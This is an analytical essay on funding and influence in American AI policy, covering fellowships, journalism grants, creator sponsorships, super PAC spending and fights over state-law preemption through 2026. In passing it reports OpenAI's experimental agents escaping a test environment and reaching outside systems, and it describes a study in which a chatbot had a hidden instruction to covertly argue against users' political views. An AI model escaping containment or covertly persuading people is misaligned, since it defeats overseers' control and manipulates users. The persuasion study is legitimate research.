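That September Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside CSET's director. Mitt Romney, a Republican senator, said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Legislators rarely say that particular witnesses affected how they feel about a subject, though "underscored" suggests that Romney was already frightened.

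### Fellows in Congress

Horizon pays the salaries of technology specialists who work temporarily in government, as a 1970 law allows. In 2023 it had fellows working for three senators leading work on AI legislation, though one of the fellows mainly handled biosecurity. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Richard Blumenthal while the senator was promoting a licensing system for AI companies. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether the fellow had helped with the plan.

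Lazzaro (2023), who summarised the investigation for Fortune, described Open Philanthropy as "covertly" wielding influence. That goes too far, because Horizon listed its fellows and their placements on its website. Politico added the connection to Open Philanthropy, which had "effectively created" Horizon. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said it now operated independently but wouldn't say how much of its money still came from the foundation. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later gave part of the answer, reporting that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

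Both organisations said they didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. But in a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy had said it would consider candidates who "share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Some fellows have since published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments.

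A senator's office knows who pays its fellow, but other legislators and voters may not. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the congressional ethics office, called for full disclosure. He compared Horizon to a pro-Israel lobby group using a separate foundation to pay for foreign policy staff.

Senator Jim Banks also hosted a fellow before he introduced the GAIN AI Act on chip exports. His office didn't respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had shaped the bill. Horizon says that fellows' work is "entirely driven by their host organization". For both senators, there is a payment and a bill the funder would probably welcome, but no draft or email connects the two.

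### Journalists on fellowships

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, Time and The Verge. It took 16 fellows in 2025, up from seven the year before. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, the center names Open Philanthropy as its largest donor and reports receiving between $100,000 and $1 million each from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a campaign group that warns about AI.

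In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. FLI appeared in the story, but NBC didn't tell readers that FLI helped fund the reporter's fellowship. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that NBC quietly added a disclosure after OpenAI complained privately.

OpenAI was right about the omission, because readers were entitled to know that an organisation in the story had helped to pay the reporter. However, the company objected to the funding but did not dispute the facts, and there is no evidence that FLI suggested or edited the story. Tarbell says it keeps a strict firewall between donors and coverage. Several host newsrooms told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows, and Coefficient Giving says it has no part in coverage decisions.

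Funders can influence coverage by choosing which reporters to support, without interfering in any story. The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects. It didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, who may have covered the same subjects. Many of the articles it lists are about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes or data centres' energy use rather than human extinction.

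AI companies pay for journalism too. OpenAI committed $5 million plus $3 million in technology credits to the American Journalism Project, which supports local newsrooms, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). OpenAI's *Supporting journalism from classrooms to newsrooms* also lists support for a programme that helps large local news organisations hire AI engineers. Both commitments are public and pay mostly for tools and technical staff, so they give OpenAI less direct influence over what newspapers print about AI, though an editor who depends on the money might still hesitate to offend the donor.

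### Who funds the watchdogs

Tarbell also publishes Transformer, whose reporters investigated American Edge's advertisements, Build American AI's mailing list and OpenAI's ties to Leading the Future. Much of the evidence about industry money therefore comes from a publication that depends on Coefficient Giving, a donor on the other side of the argument.

Transformer discloses its donors, though not perfectly. It had to update its article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* to add that Longview Philanthropy, which the article discusses, had given money to Tarbell. Tarbell doesn't accept donations from companies that develop the most advanced AI, and it doesn't currently accept them from those companies' employees.

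Readers can check much of what Transformer found against tax returns and Meta's advertising library, so its funding isn't a good reason to reject those findings. A bigger worry is that a newsroom that investigated industry groups more thoroughly than safety groups could accidentally mislead readers with only true stories, much like the propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' simulation. Transformer does sometimes examine its own side. Its article on Anthropic's wealth quotes a warning that nonprofits taking the money could look like "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders".

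It is less clear who funds the Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, or the Tech Oversight Project. Both campaign openly for tighter control of technology companies, so readers can take their views into account, but they can't account for the influence of donors whose interests are unknown.

### Paying online creators

For about a decade, safety donors concentrated on universities, think tanks and government. More recently they have turned to the general public, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, and another paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. The 2025 and 2026 videos on ControlAI's own channel had just over 8,000 views in total. FLI has funded 30 projects through a programme that planned to spend $100,000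 a month.

The Frame Fellowship, a separate eight-week program, requires creators to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society. They can meet the quota with videos about job losses as well as catastrophe, which gives them much more freedom than SM4's script for Build American AI would have. Still, a viewer who suddenly sees a creator posting mostly about AI would want to know about the quota.

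ControlAI and FLI spoke openly to The Philadelphia Inquirer about their programmes. The Inquirer doesn't say how each video was labelled, so it is unclear from the public evidence whether viewers always knew who had paid. What viewers knew matters more than what the groups told a reporter, since few viewers will have read the article.

A sponsor can pay to reach an audience even if the presenter doesn't share its views. Hank Green, who made the SciShow deal, wrote, "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'," though he said he takes the other views seriously. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, wanted to close a "massive awareness gap", and for that purpose Green's audience mattered more than his endorsement.

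### The employees' letter of July 2026

A more recent version of Sacks's charge is about the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped a test environment and gained access to outside systems. In the letter, published a week later, 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies called on the government to slow the automation of AI development. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation for the student newspaper Stanford Review, presents the letter as part of a premeditated campaign.

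Two nonprofits, Guidelight and Encode, helped organise the letter. Wang connects them to effective altruism through donors, past jobs, a 2016 conference talk and an account on the movement's online forum. The connections look real, but having a forum account isn't the same as taking a payment. The letter also named both organisations, and Encode publishes a list of its supporters.

Some of Wang's financial evidence is weaker than it looks. He says two congressmen who introduced AI bills that week had accepted donations from Anthropic. Companies can't legally give to federal candidates' campaigns, so any such money must have come from employees or a political committee. He also describes Public First as primarily funded by Anthropic, but most of the money Public First Action had raised by June came from other donors.

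The organisers were evidently ready to act quickly, and shared donors may have helped. But the breach had just given employees an obvious reason to sign. People at Anthropic's rivals signed too, which would be odd if the aim was to help Anthropic.

### Donors' stakes in Anthropic

Critics of safety advocacy often say that its real purpose is to help Anthropic, whose early investors included Moskovitz and Tallinn. Moskovitz joined a $124 million funding round in 2021, and Forbes estimated his and Tuna's stake at about $500 million in late 2025.

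Open Philanthropy and RAND also had personal ties to Anthropic. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. Five months after RAND's AI grant, Jason Matheny, who runs RAND, joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Open Philanthropy said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND said the same of Matheny.

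Safety rules would make money for these investors only if they helped Anthropic more than they hurt it. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would entrench those already in the lead. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules aimed only at the most powerful models would burden the richest companies, not start-ups.

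Whether a safety law would help Anthropic commercially depends on what the law requires. A mandatory $10 million audit would put small companies out of business unless the law exempted them. It wouldn't help Anthropic against OpenAI or Google, because companies with billions in revenue can easily afford it. Anthropic would gain on them mainly if the law required precautions that Anthropic already took and they didn't. That would be a commercial advantage, but a company that sincerely believed in those precautions would want the same law.

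Some evidence counts against a commercial motive. Tuna and Moskovitz helped give $1 million to FLI about a decade ago, before Anthropic existed, and their foundation's $30 million grant went to a company that later became Anthropic's main rival. In June 2023, several Open Philanthropy grantees supported licensing, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". In early 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", as Tuna told Forbes.

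That move prevents them from profiting personally, but their philanthropy still has more to spend if Anthropic does well. If a law raised the value of a $500 million stake by 10 percent, the philanthropy would have another $50 million for grants. That is only about 5 percent of the AI grants Good Ventures expected to make in 2026, so it would be a weak reason to distort the whole programme, though the stake is probably worth more now than when Forbes valued it.

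Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". PauseAI wants a halt that would apply to everyone, including Anthropic. A funder protecting its investment might turn such a group down, but so might one that thought a halt was unrealistic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who warns about AI, doesn't believe that advocates are trying to help the companies, but he worries that many are "too cozy" with them to propose rules that would really hurt them.

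Conflicts of interest are likely to grow. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and Transformer estimated the pledges at $37.8 billion when the company was worth $380 billion. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that Anthropic went public in November 2026 and ended its first day worth about $1.75 trillion. At that price, the same holdings would make the pledges worth around $175 billion, or somewhat less if new shares have diluted the founders' stakes.

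Some of that money may go to organisations that assess Anthropic's safety. METR, which tests AI models, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives. Several other safety nonprofits have no published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their valuations. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and said he had "basically no idea" how much its donors would give. Anthropic says good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

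### Safety groups and race framing

Safety donors have also helped build the case for keeping chips from China. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser listed the chip export controls among concrete achievements against the worst AI risks, and credited people working "mostly behind-the-scenes" for years. Matheny told RAND's staff in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed new export controls". Both men had reason to emphasise their own side's influence, but they claim an effect on policy towards China, and Leading the Future cannot show one for its videos.

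Supporting the controls doesn't require race framing. Someone might want a larger American lead so that laboratories have more time for testing, whereas Leading the Future uses the race to argue against rules that would take up laboratories' time. In practice the two arguments are hard to separate. The Washington Examiner found effective altruists and national security hawks making similar arguments about China's military and America's supply of chips, and Anthropic explained its first gift to Public First Action partly as a way to stay ahead. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China may start racing because it keeps hearing that it already is, talk of a race is risky even when the speaker wants stricter safety rules.

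### How the two sides compare

The industry side has raised about $250 million in political money, more than the safety side. Leading the Future's network reported over $140 million by April 2026. Meta put $45 million into one group of its own and $65 million into two others, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*. On the safety side, Public First Action had raised roughly $100 million by July, including Anthropic's second gift. Guardrails Alliance, which has support from technology workers and teachers' unions, had raised $11.7 million, according to Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026).

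*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $44.4 million in spending on federal candidates by super PACs that support AI regulation and $27.9 million by the industry's super PACs. Leading the Future, an industry super PAC, saved much of its money, and Greg Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI, as Curi reports. Much of Meta's money was meant for state politics, which federal figures don't cover.

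These totals also depend on how Anthropic is classified. The Campaign Legal Center groups Anthropic, OpenAI, and their executives and investors as one industry that has given over $180 million to political groups. That grouping makes sense for a study of corporate power, but less so for measuring support for regulation, since Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz often paid for opposite messages.

Outside elections, the safety side has an unusually large source of charitable money. The $1 billion a year in AI grants is hard to compare with the industry's spending on advocacy, because the grants include laboratory research and no similar total exists for what AI companies spend on think tanks, fellowships and publicity. American Edge, the best-documented industry group, took in about $168 million over six years.

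Neither side is consistently more open. Foundations and their grantees have usually published who pays them, even when they didn't tell an audience at the time, as with NBC's readers. In elections, the industry side is more open, because Leading the Future must name its donors while most of Public First Action's are anonymous. But the industry groups Build American AI and American Edge also keep their donors private.

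The donors' motives differ more clearly. Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman stand to make money if AI companies face fewer rules. Moskovitz and Tuna have given up personal profit from their Anthropic stake, although Anthropic itself and its staff have not. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a crypto investment fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi he began donating after seeing Leading the Future's fundraising. He feared a repeat of 2024, when crypto money influenced what candidates would say. His explanation is plausible because he has no obvious commercial reason to want AI regulated.

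The worst deception so far has come from contractors working for the industry's side. Nothing comparable to the John Doomer account or Acutus's invented reporter has come to light among safety groups. Safety groups may have behaved better, but a similar scheme on their side might also have been less likely to come out, because several of the journalists and watchdogs who look hardest for such schemes take money from safety donors or share their aims.

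## What the spending changed in opinion and in law

The two main AI super PAC networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to Sledge. That year the public grew angrier about data centres and job losses, and Congress still didn't override state AI laws. Leading the Future's donors wanted neither result, though they might have done worse without the spending.

### What Americans want

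Most Americans want AI regulated. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, Eric Schmidt's think tank, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, gave people in seven countries a similar choice in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of invented plans for regulating AI. A plan could put innovation or safety first, give control to governments or companies, and work nationally or internationally. Because these features varied at random, they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices. Across the seven countries, people chose plans that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than plans that put innovation first. The preference in the United States, where about 2,000 people took part, was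 among the strongest.

People with high incomes, good educations and professional jobs leaned less strongly towards safety. Most members of Congress fit that description, so they may find the case for speed more appealing than their voters do.

None of the plans mentioned China, though, and a voter might favour safety rules until someone says the rules will let China win the AI race. Researchers could test this by having a random half of participants read the race argument before choosing a plan. No published experiment seems to have done so. The closest is a 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, which didn't ask about safety rules but gave Americans different messages about an AI arms race with China. People who read about the dangers of an arms race preferred cooperation with China to more spending on military AI. People who read that the US should stay ahead agreed about equally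 with both.

These surveys measured opinion at one moment, so they can't establish what any campaign changed. The effect on national opinion was probably too small for a poll to detect. Build American AI's online ads had 10 to 12 million views by March 2026. If 11 million different adults saw one and one in a hundred changed their mind, that would be 110,000 people, or about 0.04 percent of American adults.

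Campaigners against the industry have also commissioned polls. In June 2026 The Tech Oversight Project announced that majorities in two congressional districts opposed weakening state laws on chatbot safety and catastrophic risk. The group was fighting a bill by those districts' representatives at the time, so its polls deserve the same caution as American Edge's.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, another critic of the industry, told Sledge that AI companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". If he is right, voters were weighing the industry's messages about China against the data centers they could see near their homes.

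### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much a chatbot's hidden persuasion changes people's views during everyday use. They built a chatbot and had registered voters use it for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of these groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

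To make the results easier to interpret, the researchers treated answers to a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as votes. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the vote by about 1 percentage point, with a 95 percent confidence interval from -1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could have been zero. The researchers detected a small shift, of 0.034 standard deviations, on a more sensitive three-question scale. The single open conversation moved the vote by 21 points.

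The covert version had so little effect partly because basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4 percent of conversations. Four in ten people in the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics.

Rarity explains only part of the small effect. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those people, only a fifth of the 0.36 that the open conversation achieved. A passing remark seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument. People in the covert group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

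Coefficient Giving paid for the study, but the reassuring result hardly suits a funder that worries about AI.

The experiment is only a loose guide to influencer campaigns. The chatbot hid its purpose and worked its argument into conversations about other topics. SM4's script for Build American AI hid who was paying but made China the subject of the whole video, so anyone who watched would get the full message. Such a video could be more persuasive than the covert chatbot, especially if viewers have trusted the speaker for years.

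But a video can't answer a viewer's objections, so 21 points is probably far too high an estimate of its effect. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, which are more like influencer videos than chatbots are. People may also be harder to persuade about China than about basic income, which Velez and colleagues chose because few Americans have firm views on it.

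### Attempts to override state laws

Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried several times since 2025 to stop states from regulating AI.

| Date | Proposal | Who used race framing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws | Senator Ted Cruz | The House passed it 215 to 214, and the Senate removed it 99 to 1 |
| November to December 2025 | Preemption in the annual defence bill | President Trump | Republican leaders dropped it |
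| December 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws | President Trump | Trump signed it, but it can't cancel state laws by itself |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a draft with three years of preemption | Its sponsors, in milder terms | The sponsors revised it |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption | Representative Erin Houchin, a cosponsor | Congress hadn't passed it by early December |

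Cruz chairs the Senate committee that handles technology. When he announced a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", as Abiri records. The moratorium he championed would have blocked state laws specifically about AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing", in the words of LawAI, a legal think tank.

Neither vote on the moratorium clearly showed what members of Congress thought of the race argument. In the House, the moratorium was one provision in a huge tax and spending bill, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known it was there. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the effort to remove it. She had agreed to a five-year version with Cruz but abandoned the deal because she thought it would let technology companies exploit children and artists.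 Cruz then voted to remove the moratorium too, so the 99 votes for removal included senators who still wanted preemption.

The Senate voted on the moratorium a month before Leading the Future began, so the network played no part in its progress or defeat. By November 2025 Republicans were again looking for a way to pass preemption, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Trump warned that China would "easily catch us" in the AI race without a single federal standard, and Leading the Future and Build American AI spent $10 million campaigning for one.

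The attempt to block state AI laws through the defense bill failed within weeks. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The article also cites a Forbes report that safety donors were helping to defend state AI laws in a $150 million fight over them. The industry may have lost partly because its opponents also had money, but many Republicans also dislike taking power from the states.

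Days later Trump signed his executive order. It described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order gave Leading the Future part of what it wanted without a vote in Congress. But the $10 million may have made no difference, because Trump had demanded preemption before the network's campaign had much time to work, and David Sacks wanted it too.

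By June 2026, supporters of preemption were offering federal safety rules in return. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had backed the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also turn leading safety laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal ones, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), and authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, the government centre that tests AI models, up from $15 million now.

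LawAI called the draft a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it. The Tech Oversight Project reported that Sam Altman went to see the House speaker, Mike Johnson, about the draft.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, the same week as OpenAI's disclosure about its escaped agents. Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the escape as a reason to pass the bill. She said innovation and guardrails were both necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Houchin was using competition with other countries to support audits and incident reports, a year after Cruz, a fellow Republican,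 had used it to argue against regulation.

The FRONTIER Act will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will take control of both chambers at the same time. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but thinks a federal standard is possible.

### Tighter control in the name of security

The events of June 2026 suggest that industry money did not control the Trump administration's AI policy. That month Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most powerful models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions*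 (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

Security seems to have been a large part of the reason. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as an attempt to oversee the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models, and LawAI ties the White House's change of direction to Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April. One commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* called the order a "significant loss" for Sacks and others who wanted faster development. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the industry had counted heavily on Trump's hands-off approach and was reeling, and that some in it even missed Biden's style of regulation.

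The order could still have been stricter. According to the same commentator, Trump had declined to sign an almost identical version with 90 days of review instead of 30. Companies or Sacks may have won that change, but the public record doesn't show who did. The order also disclaims any mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that Trump couldn't lawfully have imposed licensing without authority from Congress, so the disclaimer isn't good evidence of lobbying.

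Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the system is. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls it "voluntary" in name only.

The action against Anthropic is weaker evidence that security concerns outweighed commercial ones. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the action followed a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. But the government already had a bad relationship with Anthropic, and Transformer couldn't tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

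The legal basis was also shaky. Export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is doubtful that this covers answers a model hasn't produced yet. A Biden-era rule would have put some models on the export control list directly, but Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded it in May 2025.

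The order is better evidence because it wasn't aimed at one company. OpenAI also had to deal with the new system, despite Greg Brockman's donations to Leading the Future. The race argument may even have hurt the companies that used it. If AI decides which country is most powerful, the government has a security reason to inspect the best models and control who can use them.

### Influence short of passing or killing a law

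Companies can also affect which questions politicians discuss, how long a decision takes and what the final text requires. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), before the AI super PACs existed. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which issues reach policymakers. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information.

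The interviews provide a useful list of suspicions, and later studies have examined some of them. Tran and colleagues found little sign of information control in the public comments they examined, and Leach, who studied Senate hearings, couldn't establish who had influenced whom.

The return of preemption is a plausible example of agenda-setting, since few proposals that lose 99 to 1 in the Senate come back within five months. Leading the Future's campaign may have helped, but a president who wants a proposal back on the agenda can put it there without a super PAC. States also influenced the agenda. In 2025 Congress was deciding whether to block state laws and replace them with almost nothing, and by 2026 it was discussing which state requirements to copy.

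The clearest example of delay is California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how Representative Zoe Lofgren and others objected that there was little scientific evidence of such dangers. The state legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

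Casper and colleagues compare such calls for evidence with the methods of the tobacco and oil industries. They object that companies hold much of the evidence about their own models, so waiting for more evidence before requiring disclosure makes that evidence harder to get.

They also found that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy hadn't listed their ties to AI companies in it. One of the five was a vice president at Meta. The authors later added a note that some affiliations were missing, without naming them. Nobody has shown that a company paid for the article, so on present evidence this is a case of undeclared interests, not paid advocacy.

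The call for evidence didn't prevent regulation in California. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and one of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote that article and co-founded an AI company. Their report helped lead to SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Opponents of SB 1047 therefore gained a year's delay and a milder law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but drops SB 1047's requirement that they be able to shut a model down.

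In New York, the industry's influence is easiest to see in the wording of the RAISE Act. The legislature passed the act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, and the version she agreed to in December cut the maximum to $1 million and followed California's law more closely, though she may have wanted the two states' rules to match anyway. She signed it about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws, which evidently didn't deter her or the legislature. In June 2026 the legislature unanimously passed a bill to protect children from harmful chatbots, according to The Tech Oversight Project.

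Safety groups have changed legal texts too. The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the June draft could override several state laws besides the three on advanced models. After criticism from several sides, Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, had raised concerns about the draft but praised the new version in a statement published by Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill would still override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.
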